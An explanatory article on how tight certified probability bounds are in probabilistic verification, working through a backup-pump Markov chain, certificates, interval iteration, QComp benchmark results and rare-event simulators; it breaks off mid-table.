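# How tight certified probability bounds are on published verification benchmarks

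## What a certified probability bound is and how its tightness is measured

A certified probability bound is a number proven to lie above or below the probability of an event in a mathematical model. The branch of computer science that develops software to compute such bounds is called probabilistic or quantitative verification. Its models describe network protocols, fault-tolerant hardware, chemical reactions and robots, and it is typically used to find how likely a system is to reach an unwanted state. Engineers mostly need upper bounds, and in safety work they need very small ones, near one in a million or well below. Benchmark results published by tool developers are the main evidence on whether current tools can deliver useful bounds that small for models of realistic systems. These results need careful reading because papers differ in how they measure how close a bound is to the true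 probability, and because a bound holds only for the model in which it was proved.

### A pump with a backup

Suppose, for example, that a main pump has to run until a job is done, with a backup pump standing by, and that time passes in one-hour steps. In each hour on the main pump, there is a probability of 0.1 that the job ends and the operator switches everything off, 0.0001 that the main pump breaks and the backup takes over, and 0.8999 that the main pump keeps running. In each hour on the backup, there is a probability of 0.001 that the backup breaks too, leaving both pumps down, and 0.999 that the main pump is repaired and resumes.

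This is a Markov chain. It has four states (main pump running, backup running, off, both down) and moves between them with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The chance that it ever enters "both down" is a reachability probability, which *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) defines as the total probability of all paths from the initial state to the target. There are infinitely many such paths, but nobody has to add them up. Write p for the probability of failure starting from the main pump and q for the probability starting from the backup. Looking one hour ahead gives two equations:

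p = 0.8999p + 0.0001q
q = 0.001 + 0.999p

The first gives q = 1001p, and substituting this into the second gives p = 1/1,000,001, a shade under one in a million.

Suppose the operator has a choice when the backup is running. The operator may wait for the repair as before, or abandon the job and shut down, which ends in failure with probability 0.0002 and otherwise ends safely. A Markov chain with choices left open is a Markov decision process (MDP), and a rule that settles every choice is a strategy. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, treat the Markov chain as the special case in which every state offers just one action. An MDP has a separate reachability probability for each strategy, so tools report the smallest or the largest. Here the probability of failure is 1 in 1,000,001 if the operator waits and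 about 1 in 5 million if the operator shuts down. The smaller figure is relevant if a careful operator makes the choice, and the larger if an adversary or someone unpredictable does.

Equations with two unknowns are easy to solve, but a benchmark model has one unknown for every state, and the number of states multiplies as components are added. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues note in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time, whereas the iterative methods that most competing tools use can take exponential time in the worst case. Those methods usually stop at an approximation, so their users need bounds on the remaining error.

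### Proof and sampling

Suppose a tool prints 10⁻⁶ as an upper bound for the pump. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a way to check this without trusting the tool. Each state gets a number, here 10⁻⁶ for "main pump running", 0.001001 for "backup running", 1 for "both down" and 0 for "off". The check computes, for each state, the average of the numbers one step later. If no state's average exceeds its own number, then every number is an upper bound on the probability of failure from that state. For the main pump the average is 0.8999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.0001 × 0.001001, which is exactly 10⁻⁶. For the backup it is 0.001 + 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.001000999, slightly less than 0.001001. The operator's other option, shutting down, gives an average of 0.0002, which is also below 0.001001, so no strategy pushes the risk above 10⁻⁶. The list of numbers is a certificate, and anyone can check it in exact fractions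 without knowing how the tool found it. For programs and controllers with infinitely many states, a certificate based on the same principle is called a supermartingale certificate.

A lower bound needs a second check besides the reversed inequality, because "off" leads only to itself, so any number assigned to it, even 1, equals its own average and passes the first check. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second list, which proves that the target is a finite number of steps away from every state with a positive number. If waiting is the only option, 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ for the main pump (two steps from failure) and 0.001 for the backup (one step) pass both checks, so the risk lies between 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

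Most tools print no certificate. The better ones run a sound algorithm, meaning one mathematically proven to always report bounds that contain the true value, and print the lower and upper bounds. These bounds also count as certified because they don't rely on sampling, although bugs and rounding can still make them wrong.

The alternative is to simulate the model many times and count failures. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) explains how a suitable formula turns the counts into a confidence interval. If one repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of the intervals (or whatever level the user picks) would contain the true probability, but one can't tell from a single interval whether it does. Simulation needs to store little more than the current state, so it works on models far too large to store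 in full.

How many runs would support the claim that a risk is below 10⁻⁶? In the best case none of them fails. If the true risk were 10⁻⁶ or more, n runs would all succeed with probability at most (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2,995,731,

or about three million. This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact method that Budde and colleagues recommend, applied to the upper end only. The two-sided version splits the 5% between both ends and takes 3.7 million. At a millisecond per run, three million runs take fifty minutes.

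Other formulas give very different answers. The Okamoto bound, which several tools use, limits the absolute error and requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, that is 1.8 trillion runs. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution can instead be too narrow. After any number of failure-free runs it shrinks to [0, 0], which implies that there is no risk. A 2024 survey by Budde and colleagues found that the default method is provably sound in five of the eight tools that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs, but in only two of the ten that sample until they reach a requested precision.

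Even with the right formula, three million clean runs do not make a certified bound. A pump whose risk is exactly 10⁻⁶ passes the test one time in twenty, and a pump with twice that risk passes one time in four hundred. Requiring about 13.8 million clean runs would cut the one-in-twenty chance to one in a million, but no number of runs would cut it to zero. The test can also reject pumps that meet the threshold, a fault that is easier to overlook. The pump in the example barely meets it and would fail about 95% of the time, since three million runs produce three failures on average. Even a pump ten times safer would show at least one failure in about a quarter of such tests. The certificate, by contrast, shows with two lines of arithmetic that the pump meets the threshold, however close the true value is to it.

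### Width and ratio

Two measures describe how close a pair of bounds is. Bound width is the upper bound minus the lower bound. Bound ratio is the upper bound divided by the lower bound, or by the true value if it is known. Which measure a paper reports matters a great deal for rare events but hardly at all for probabilities near one half.

| Certified bounds | Width | Ratio | Is the risk at most 10⁻⁶? |
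|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.5] | 0.1 | 1.25 | no |
| [0, 10⁻⁴] | 10⁻⁴ | undefined | unknown |
| [0, 10⁻⁶] | 10⁻⁶ | undefined | yes |
| [5 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶] | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | yes |
| [9.9 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶] | 10⁻⁸ | 1.01 | yes |

The interval [0, 0.0001] is only a hundredth of a percentage point wide, but the event could still be impossible or happen once in ten thousand runs, which is a hundred times too often for a one-in-a-million target. The interval [5 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶] locates the risk to within a factor of two. It is more informative almost entirely because of where it lies and because its lower end is above zero, neither of which can be determined from its width.

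This matters in practice because approximate model checkers typically aim for an absolute error, with an interval no wider than 10⁻⁶, according to Chatterjee and colleagues. For the pump, that permits the answer [0, 10⁻⁶]. It also permits [5 × 10⁻⁷, 1.5 × 10⁻⁶], which leaves open whether the pump meets the threshold. In their own experiments, Chatterjee and colleagues instead required a relative difference of at most 10⁻⁶. The organisers of QComp, a friendly competition between verification tools, did the same for the sound numerical methods in its 2020 round. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, the report on that round by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, gives the stopping rule as upper bound minus lower bound ≤ ε times the lower bound. This means the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is at most 1 + ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the pump's risk would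 be known to about six significant digits.

The same problem arises in reverse when a paper reports the probability of success. Bounds of [0.9999, 0.999999] on success have a ratio of 1.0001, which looks very tight, but the equivalent bounds on failure are [10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴], which have a ratio of 100. For safety purposes, the ratio has to be computed for the rare outcome.

The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is undefined when the lower bound is zero, and some methods produce no lower bound. In either case, a reader can compare the upper bound with a simulation estimate, but the resulting ratio is itself an estimate with a confidence interval.

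### Meeting a threshold and knowing a risk

An upper bound is enough to show that a risk is below 10⁻⁶, and it can be loose if the system is safe enough. If the true risk is 10⁻¹⁰, an upper bound of 10⁻⁶ is sufficient even though it is ten thousand times the true value. Showing that the risk lies within a narrow range requires a lower bound as well.

A lower bound is useful when the upper bound is too high to prove a design safe. With an upper bound of 10⁻⁵, the design may be unsafe or the proof may be weak. A lower bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶ would show that the design is unsafe. Lower bounds are also needed to rank two designs, because upper bounds of 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ do not show that the first design is safer. Slack also carries over when upper bounds are added. The risk of a plant with a hundred ways to fail is at most the sum of a hundred upper bounds. If each bound is ten times too high, so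 is the sum, which may then exceed a limit that the sum of the actual risks would meet.

Simulation also needs far more runs when the aim is to estimate the risk. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10%, at 95% confidence, takes roughly 384 million ordinary runs (1.96² / (0.1² × 10⁻⁶)). A probability of 10⁻⁹ takes a thousand times as many, unless the simulator steers runs towards the rare event and corrects the estimate for the steering.

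### Where such thresholds come from

The best-known numbers come from civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large airplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), bases the permitted probability of a failure condition on its severity. The average probability per flight hour should be on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less for major conditions, 10⁻⁷ or less for hazardous ones, and 10⁻⁹ or less for catastrophic ones, which kill several people and usually destroy the airplane.

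The figures go back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of the airplane's systems. The authority therefore set a target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all such causes together. Analysing every hazard against a joint target proved impractical, so it assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each one a hundredth of the target, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

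Units matter when comparing these targets with benchmark results. The pump's 10⁻⁶ is a risk per job, and a job lasts about ten hours, so the hourly risk is about 10⁻⁷. That would meet the target for a hazardous condition but exceed the target for a catastrophic condition a hundredfold. Benchmarks also differ in this way, as some concern the probability that a failure ever happens and others the probability that it happens within a time limit.

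The FAA accepts established engineering methods such as fault trees and Markov analysis, with a conservative allowance for uncertainty, and does not require certified bounds. At the 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ levels, it is prepared to treat a difference of a factor of three as "on the order of" the target. By that standard, a bound ratio of 2 is useful, and a ratio of 1.000001 is far tighter than the decision requires. The FAA also warns that a calculated probability that meets 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

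Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) demand proved bounds more directly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for developers of powerful AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee has a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which supplies the proof. They grade verifiers from level 0 to level 10. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. They give no general figure for acceptable risk and would ideally leave it to collective deliberation. One in a million, the yardstick used here, is not part of their proposal. It is convenient and well within the range that aviation uses.

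They do use a similar number to illustrate testing, writing that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the earlier calculation, a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing, so the test supports their claim at 63% confidence. Reaching 95% would take three million miles without a failure. Their main worry is the assumption that test conditions will persist. For instance, other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

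A certified bound is open to the same worry, because it is a theorem about a model. If the real backup pump breaks with probability 0.002 instead of 0.001, the real risk is 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the certificate for 10⁻⁶ is still valid for the model but not for the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for this by assuming the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, so that a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁹ to keep the allowance for model error to one in a million.

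### What the published results can show

Evidence on tightness comes from shared tool comparisons, from developers' own benchmark tables, from tests of correctness and from case studies of real systems.

The best evidence on how tools compare in speed and precision comes from shared comparisons, in which several tools attempt the same problems under agreed definitions of a correct answer. QComp covers models with discrete states. A sister competition, ARCH-COMP, has a group for random systems with continuous or mixed states, whose latest results appear in Abate et al. (2025), *ARCH-COMP25 Stochastic Models*. Neither is an outside audit. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, report that the first two rounds of QComp relied on close collaboration with the participants, most of whom were the main developers of their tools. In 2019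 the participants knew the reference answers beforehand and could have picked the loosest setting that still passed for each problem, so they agreed on one common setting. The need for comparability also limits the choice of problems. QComp's organisers kept to basic properties in 2020 so that more than one tool could compute each, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) introduces simplified benchmarks for tools that were previously not directly comparable.

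Far more numbers come from papers that present a new method, where the developers choose the benchmarks. Many explain how they chose. *Playing Games with your PET* (2024), which extends a model checker called PET, dropped very simple and very slow problems from the standard collection and added models that stress particular parts of the software. It also notes that a model's structure dictates how well an algorithm does. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) began with all 636 problems in that collection and left out 162 on which at least one algorithm failed or ran past ten minutes, including 153 on which every algorithm did. The omission is reasonable for comparing speed, but it removes the hardest quarter of the set, which matters most for judging what the methods can handle. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight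 Strategy Sampling* (2025) followed a stronger practice by fixing its 40 problems before running any experiment. A developers' table can establish that a method once achieved a certain ratio on a certain model, but not how often it would do so on other people's models. Those people may not be able to find out either, because papers often test prototypes, most of which never become maintained tools, as Andriushchenko and colleagues observe.

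Correctness tests compare reported bounds with exact answers or pass certificates to an independent checker. They can expose a wrong bound, which a table of widths and running times cannot. But exact answers are available mainly for fairly small models, and a correct bound may still be too loose to be useful, since [0, 1] is a correct bound on the probability of any event.

Case studies come closest to the practical question because they model systems that somebody has built or intends to build. They usually cover one system, with no competing tool or exact answer to compare against, and their results depend on failure rates that come from data or judgement. According to the FAA, data on component failures are typically too imprecise for accurate estimates of failure probabilities. If such a rate is uncertain by a factor of two and the risk is proportional to it, the real risk is also uncertain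 by about a factor of two, even with a certified ratio of 1.01.

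## Model checkers compared on a shared benchmark set

PRISM, Storm and mcsta are general-purpose model checkers for models with finitely many states, and all three competed in the 2019 and 2020 rounds of QComp. PRISM, first released in 2001, has a graphical interface and an input language that many benchmark models use. Storm is a C++ program about a decade old. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) presents it mainly through its Python interface. mcsta, part of the Modest Toolset, can keep a large model on disk when memory runs short. All three compute a reachability probability in broadly the same steps, and whether the result is a certified bound depends mostly on the stopping criterion.

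### From a model description to a probability

A user writes a short description of the model in terms of variables and rules, and the tool works out the states. It starts from the initial state, applies every rule that fits, stores each new state, and repeats this for the stored states until it finds no new ones. Twenty copies of the pump from the earlier example, running side by side, would have 4²⁰ states, or about a trillion. Tools store the result either explicitly, as a table of transitions, or symbolically, as a decision diagram, a compressed graph that takes little space if the model is regular.

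A search of this graph then finds the states from which reaching the target is impossible or certain. For the pump, these are "off", with probability 0, and "both down", with probability 1. The search depends only on which transitions exist, not on their probabilities.

The standard method for calculating the remaining states' values is value iteration, which starts each of them at 0. In each round, the tool replaces a state's number with the average of the numbers one step later or, if there is a choice of actions, with the largest or smallest such average. After k rounds, each number is the probability of reaching the target within k steps, so it never exceeds the true value and rises towards it. For the pump, the first round gives 0.001 for the backup, the second gives 10⁻⁷ for the main pump, and the third raises this to 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. The true value is about 10⁻⁶.

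### Why a small change proves nothing

According to Hartmanns (2021), *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, model checkers for roughly a decade stopped once the computed values changed by less than a threshold between iterations. Some measured the absolute change, and others measured the change relative to the current value.

With an absolute threshold of 10⁻⁶, value iteration on the pump stops after the second round, because the largest change in that round is 10⁻⁷, and reports a risk of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true value. With a relative threshold of 10⁻⁶, it stops after 112 rounds with an error of about eight parts in a million, which is harmless but still eight times the threshold. The distance to the true value shrinks by about a tenth per round, so the remaining changes add up to about nine times the last one. More generally, if each round multiplies the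 distance by λ, the remaining error is λ/(1 − λ) times the last change, or about a million times when λ = 0.999999.

Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege showed in 2014 how far value iteration can stop from the true probability. Their example is a Markov chain with two arms of n states each, leading away from a common start. The first step enters either arm with probability ½. Each later step moves one state outwards with probability ½ and otherwise returns to the start. By symmetry, the chain ends up at the tip of a given arm with probability ½. Value iteration passes values back from the tip one state per round, halving them each time, so the estimate at the start stays at 0 until round n and then becomes (½)ⁿ. If n = 20, that is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, and an absolute threshold of 10⁻⁶ ends the computation there, with a result of about one in a million instead of ½. A relative threshold of 10⁻⁶ ends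 it after some 770,000 rounds at about 0.19, still far below ½.

Real tools fail in the same way. Hartmanns and colleagues extended the chain by letting a controller jump straight from any state in an arm to its end, where either tip is equally likely. The smallest and largest probabilities of reaching the chosen tip are then ⅓ and ⅔, but for n = 20, both Storm and mcsta returned 0.247 and 0.500 using value iteration with the old stopping rule.

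### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege also proposed a remedy, which is to approach the true value from both sides. Interval iteration keeps two numbers for each state, a lower bound l and an upper bound u, and proceeds as follows:

1. Find the states with probability 0 or 1 and fix both numbers there. When computing a maximum, first merge end components (explained below).
2. Set l = 0 and u = 1 in every other state.
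3. In each round, replace l(s) with the average of l over the next states, taking the largest or smallest average if there are several actions. Do the same for u.
4. Stop when u − l ≤ ε × l in the initial state.

The true probability lies between l and u in every round, because averaging lower bounds gives a lower bound and averaging upper bounds gives an upper bound. The tool can therefore stop at any time and still have a sound answer. For the main pump, with each round using the numbers from the one before, the bounds develop like this:

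| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound | Bound ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| 2 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.810 | 8.1 million |
| 50 | 9.94 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00516 | 5,200 |
| 100 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.76 × 10⁻⁵ | 28 |
| 132 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.91 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 |
| 197 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.001 |
| 263 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.000001 |

The lower bound is within 1% of the true value by round 50. Almost all the remaining work goes into lowering the upper bound from 1, as is typical for rare events.

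On models that converge slowly, a sound tool runs for a long time instead of returning a wrong number. On the two-armed chain with n = 20, which has 41 states, interval iteration needs about 23 million rounds to reach ε = 10⁻⁶, and each extra state per arm doubles that number.

The algorithm merges end components because otherwise the upper bound might never fall. Suppose the operator can also switch between the main pump and a harmless test mode any number of times. To find the largest probability of failure, the algorithm takes the larger average in each state. Both states' upper bounds start at 1, so switching in either direction gives an average of 1 and both bounds stay at 1 forever, even though switching never causes a failure. The two states form an end component, a set of states in which some strategy can remain forever while moving between any two of them. The algorithm merges them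 into one state and keeps only the actions that can leave the set, after which the upper bound falls as before. The smallest probability requires no merging, because the operator could stay in test mode forever and the graph search has therefore already set that probability to 0.

If a user asks whether a risk is below a threshold and the threshold falls between the bounds, the tool should return "unknown" or continue with a smaller ε. Hartmanns found no sign that PRISM, Storm or mcsta made this check in 2021.

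### Quicker upper bounds and exact answers

Later sound methods differ mainly in how they obtain the upper bound. Sound value iteration records, for each state, the probability x of having reached the target within k steps and the probability y of still being undecided. In a Markov chain, the true value is at most x plus y times the largest value of x/(1 − y) across all states. For the main pump, this gives an upper bound of 0.008 after two rounds, compared with 0.81 for interval iteration.

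Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration with the old stopping rule, then raises the result slightly to guess an upper bound. If updating the guess once increases none of its values, the guess is a valid upper bound, by the same argument as for the pump's certificate. Otherwise, the algorithm tries again from a more accurate starting point.

Exact methods compute with fractions of unlimited length and return 1/1,000,001 for the pump. Some solve the equations by elimination. Policy iteration solves them for one strategy at a time, switching to better actions until no better ones remain. Rational search guesses the exact fraction from an approximate value and checks it. The drawback of exact methods is that numerators and denominators can grow very long. The other methods use ordinary floating-point numbers, so rounding can put even a nominally sound bound on the wrong side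 of the true value.

### The benchmark set and the first two competitions

The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set contains models from several research communities, each translated into a common format called JANI. It had 78 models in 2020, many with parameters that change their size. A benchmark instance is a model with fixed parameter values and one property to compute.

QComp used the same 100 instances in 2019 and 2020. *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, by Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues, explains that participants submitted wish lists and the organisers favoured models that several participants wanted. The set has 18 discrete-time Markov chains, 18 continuous-time Markov chains, 36 MDPs, 20 Markov automata (roughly, MDPs with random delays) and 8 probabilistic timed automata (MDPs with clocks). Only 62 of the 100 properties are reachability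 probabilities, with or without a time or cost limit. The rest are expected costs or long-run averages.

Nine tools took part each time, and each had 30 minutes per instance on a desktop computer with 12 GB of memory. The organisers chose a modest machine to bring out differences in speed and memory use. They produced reference results with exact solvers for small models and sound iterative methods for large ones, and QComp allowed participants to challenge any reference result with another tool. In 2019 the challenges exposed one wrong reference value, which came from an error in translating the model.

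In 2019, a result counted as correct if it was within 0.1% of the reference value, and tools could use the old stopping rule. Four general-purpose model checkers could all read 43 of the instances. With default settings, PRISM solved 39 of these, Storm 37, mcsta 31 and ePMC 28. With settings tuned to each instance, Storm solved all 43 and PRISM 41. The instances included Haddad and Monmege's chain, for which, by default, ePMC, mcsta and Storm returned wrong answers and PRISM, which stops after 10,000 rounds, reported an error.

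For 2020, Budde and colleagues divided the competition into tracks according to the guarantee each method can give. All tolerances are relative errors.

| Track | Permitted error | Tools | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | Storm only | no comparison |
| Floating-point correct | 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 | of 67: Storm 45, mcsta 44 |
| ε-correct | 10⁻⁶, always | 4 | of 43: Storm 42, PRISM 36, mcsta 33 |
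| Probably ε-correct | 5%, with 95% probability | 7 | of 100: Storm 87, mcsta 66, PRISM 44, modes 27, others at most 10 |
| Often ε-correct | 0.1%, no guarantee | 9 | of 100: Storm 86, mcsta 62, PRISM 54, ePMC 31, modes 19, others at most 11 |

The first two denominators count the instances that all the general-purpose tools in the comparison support. The simulator in the Modest Toolset is called modes. A new feature that chooses a suitable algorithm for each model contributed a lot to Storm's totals. With fixed default settings, Storm solved 36 of the 43 instances in the ε-correct track, the same number as PRISM.

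The ε-correct track comes closest to certified bounds, and it produced only one wrong answer, from Storm with its fixed settings. Algorithms in the floating-point track would be exact without rounding errors, but mcsta gave nine wrong answers there and Storm gave three, or seven with its fixed settings. The true counts in both tracks may be higher because some instances have no reference value to check against.

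The last track also had a ten-minute variant, in which each tool had to get as close to the true value as it could. Budde and colleagues had planned to compare the errors but dropped the idea because the model checkers found exact results for almost all instances. Bound width is therefore rarely a problem on models these tools can handle.

### What soundness and exactness cost

Since only Storm entered the exact track, the competition has no figures on how much more computation exact results require. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) reports some from runs of several Storm configurations on 96 of the same instances, with the same time and memory limits but a faster processor.

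| Storm configuration | Solved | Out of time | Out of memory | Wrong | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (stopping rule may be unsound) | 73 | 3 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Sound | 73 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Exact | 43 | 12 | 27 | 0 | 14 |

Soundness added almost no running time. The comparison is slightly biased in its favor, since the sound configuration aimed for a guaranteed error of 0.1% while the default one continued until changes fell below 10⁻⁶. But a user who needs 0.1% accuracy would have to choose similar settings, because the default stopping rule requires a safety margin and a sound one doesn't. Exact computation was much slower. It left about half of the 82 supported instances unsolved and came within 50% of the fastest configuration's time on only four instances, compared with 27 for the sound configuration.

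In QComp 2020, PRISM solved 54 instances when any method was allowed but only 44 when guaranteed bounds were required, even though the tolerance for guaranteed bounds was 50 times looser. Storm and mcsta, which used optimistic value iteration for their guaranteed bounds, solved no fewer instances under that requirement.

The 2023 round of QComp covered more advanced problems, including rare events, and did not repeat the comparison on basic ones. For the basic problems, the main later evidence is a 2023 conference paper, *A Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, and the revised version that Hartmanns and colleagues published in March 2026. The revision compares algorithms within Storm and mcsta on 80 instances that at least one algorithm had solved in under two minutes. Each run was limited to 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. In Storm, interval iteration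 and optimistic value iteration each solved 77 instances with no wrong answers, while ordinary value iteration gave five wrong answers. In mcsta, interval iteration gave 12 wrong answers, which Hartmanns and colleagues attribute at least partly to bugs in how it merges end components.

Exact methods have improved but still lag behind other methods. Rational search solved 25 of the 80 instances. Exact policy iteration solved 27 when it treated each model as a whole and up to 50 when it split each model into parts and solved them one after another. It solved still more when it started from a good strategy found by ordinary value iteration.

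Linear programming gives the exact optimum in theory, but most solvers use floating-point numbers and accept small violations of the constraints. On the extended two-armed model, all nine floating-point solvers that Hartmanns and colleagues tried returned about ½ instead of the true values once n was large enough. The weakest solvers first failed just beyond n = 18, and the strongest just beyond n = 34. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ moved the limit for two leading solvers, Gurobi and HiGHS, to n = 28. A solver's tolerance limits how far its answer may violate each equation, but on a slow chain even a tiny violation can accompany a large error in the probability.

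The usual ranking reverses on a separate set of 200 MDPs, which come from software that monitors a running system and estimates its current risk. These models have many transitions back to the initial state, like the two-armed chain. Ordinary value iteration gave wrong results on many of them, and policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better. Hartmanns and colleagues still obtained a reference result for all 200. Models of safety-critical equipment can have the same structure, because a system that is repaired after every fault keeps returning to its starting state.

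### Model size and rare events

Storm's default configuration ran out of memory on 16 instances and out of time on 3. Budde and colleagues plot running times without state counts, so their results do not show how large a model each tool solved. With explicit storage, interval iteration needs two eight-byte numbers per state and at least twelve bytes per transition. At four transitions per state, that is 64 bytes per state, so 12 GB could hold at most about 190 million states, and fewer in practice because the tool must also keep track of the states it has already found. Fourteen copies of the pump together have 268 million states, which would not fit. Decision diagrams can store much larger models if they are regular. When Storm was free to choose its method, it ran out of memory on 7 instances instead of 16.

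The ε-correct track's tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is a relative error, so a tool can meet it by computing the probability of a common event, such as 0.3, to six digits. Meeting the tolerance is therefore not in itself evidence about one-in-a-million events. For an event with probability 10⁻⁶, the tolerance permits an absolute error of only 10⁻¹².

Small probabilities are not especially hard for interval iteration. Making the pump's failure ten times rarer adds only about 22 rounds to the 263, because the upper bound must fall by another factor of ten. Floating-point numbers also keep about 16 significant digits at both 10⁻¹² and 0.3. These advantages disappear if the tool computes the probability of success instead, because the ratio between the bounds can be close to 1 for success but far from 1 for failure.

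The competition report does not list the reference values, so it is harder to establish how many of the 100 instances concern rare events. The simulator's running times rule some out. In 2020, modes did not use its special methods for rare events, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 5% would have taken it about 1.5 billion ordinary runs. It finished more than 20 of the 36 Markov chain instances in a few seconds each, so none of those can involve a probability near 10⁻⁶. At most 15 Markov chain instances could involve one that small, plus an unknown number of the 64 models of other types, most of which modes could not simulate because they contain open choices.

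Hartmanns and colleagues' later comparison includes very small probabilities, at least in the monitoring models, but scores them leniently. A result counts as correct if its relative error is at most 0.1%, or if both it and the true value are below 10⁻⁸. A tool that returned 10⁻¹⁰ for a true probability of 9 × 10⁻⁹ would therefore count as correct despite being too low by a factor of 90.

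## Rare events: simulation estimates and sound bounds compared

The 2023 round of QComp had a rare-events category with ten properties, whose probabilities range from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ down to about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Four of the five entrants are simulators, which report statistical estimates. The fifth, Ragtimer, reports certified lower bounds but no upper bounds, so none of the results prove that a probability is below a given limit. The results still allow a direct comparison of simulation estimates and certified lower bounds on events with probabilities near one in a million.

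### How simulators reach rare events

Ordinary simulation of the pump from the earlier example produces one failure in a million runs. Importance sampling makes failures common by changing the probabilities in the simulation, then weights each failing run to undo the change. Leaving out the hours in which nothing happens, the main pump breaks before the job ends with probability 1/1001, and the backup then breaks before the repair with probability 1/1000. Suppose the simulator raises both probabilities to ½. A run in which both pumps break at the first opportunity now has probability ¼ instead of 1/1,001,000, so it counts as 4/1,001,000 of a failure, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. A failure after one repair counts 1/250 as much, and safe runs count as zero. The average over all runs is then 10⁻⁶, the true risk. Estimating it to within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 1,150 runs, compared with 384 million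 for ordinary simulation.

The gain depends on how well the new probabilities suit the model. Daigle, Roh and colleagues automated the choice of these probabilities in *Automated estimation of rare event probabilities in biochemical systems* (2011), and cut the simulation time for one event in a model of yeast cells from a projected 600 years to three hours.

Importance splitting keeps the model's original probabilities. It divides the path to the rare event into levels, and whenever a run reaches a new level, the simulator makes several copies and continues each one independently. One queue in the QComp set overflows at six customers, and the probability that it does so before emptying is 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰. If it starts with one customer, a run must reach five new levels, with an average chance of about 1 in 64 at each. Those chances are far easier to estimate than their product. The method needs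 an importance function, which assigns each state a number for how close it is to the target. The length of the queue would work here. Splitting helps little if there are few levels between normal operation and failure, as in a machine that stops when two parts break.

### Ten properties and four simulators

Andriushchenko and colleagues used seven models, of which two are queueing networks, three describe chemical reactions, and two are fault trees, which specify how component failures combine into a system failure. One queueing network has three queues and accounts for four properties. The other has seven queues, with delays that don't follow the exponential distribution of a Markov chain.

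DFTRES uses importance sampling and specialises in fault trees with repair. FIG and modes use importance splitting and derive an importance function from the model automatically, though modes also accepts one supplied by the user. StormDFTRES applies splitting to fault trees without repair. Each tool ran for 1, 5, 10 and 30 minutes in a virtual machine. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals after 30 minutes, written with the same power of ten as the reference value. A dash means the tool doesn't support the problem.

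| Event | Reference | DFTRES | FIG | modes | StormDFTRES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue overflows before it empties | 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2 ± 0.0002 | 9.3 ± 0.2 | 9.1 ± 0.8 | – |
| Same, within 565 time units | 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2 ± 0.0003 | 9.2 ± 0.2 | 9.3 ± 0.1 | – |
| Queue overflows at any point within 565 time units | 9.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 9.1 ± 2 | 9.1 ± 0.3 | – |
| Queue at overflow level, long-run share of time | 5.64 × 10⁻¹¹ | failed | 5.5 ± 0.2 | – | – |
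| Seven-queue network, 30 or more customers in the last queue, long-run share of time | ≈ 7.57 × 10⁻¹⁵ | – | 8.8 ± 3 | 8.3 ± 0.4 | – |
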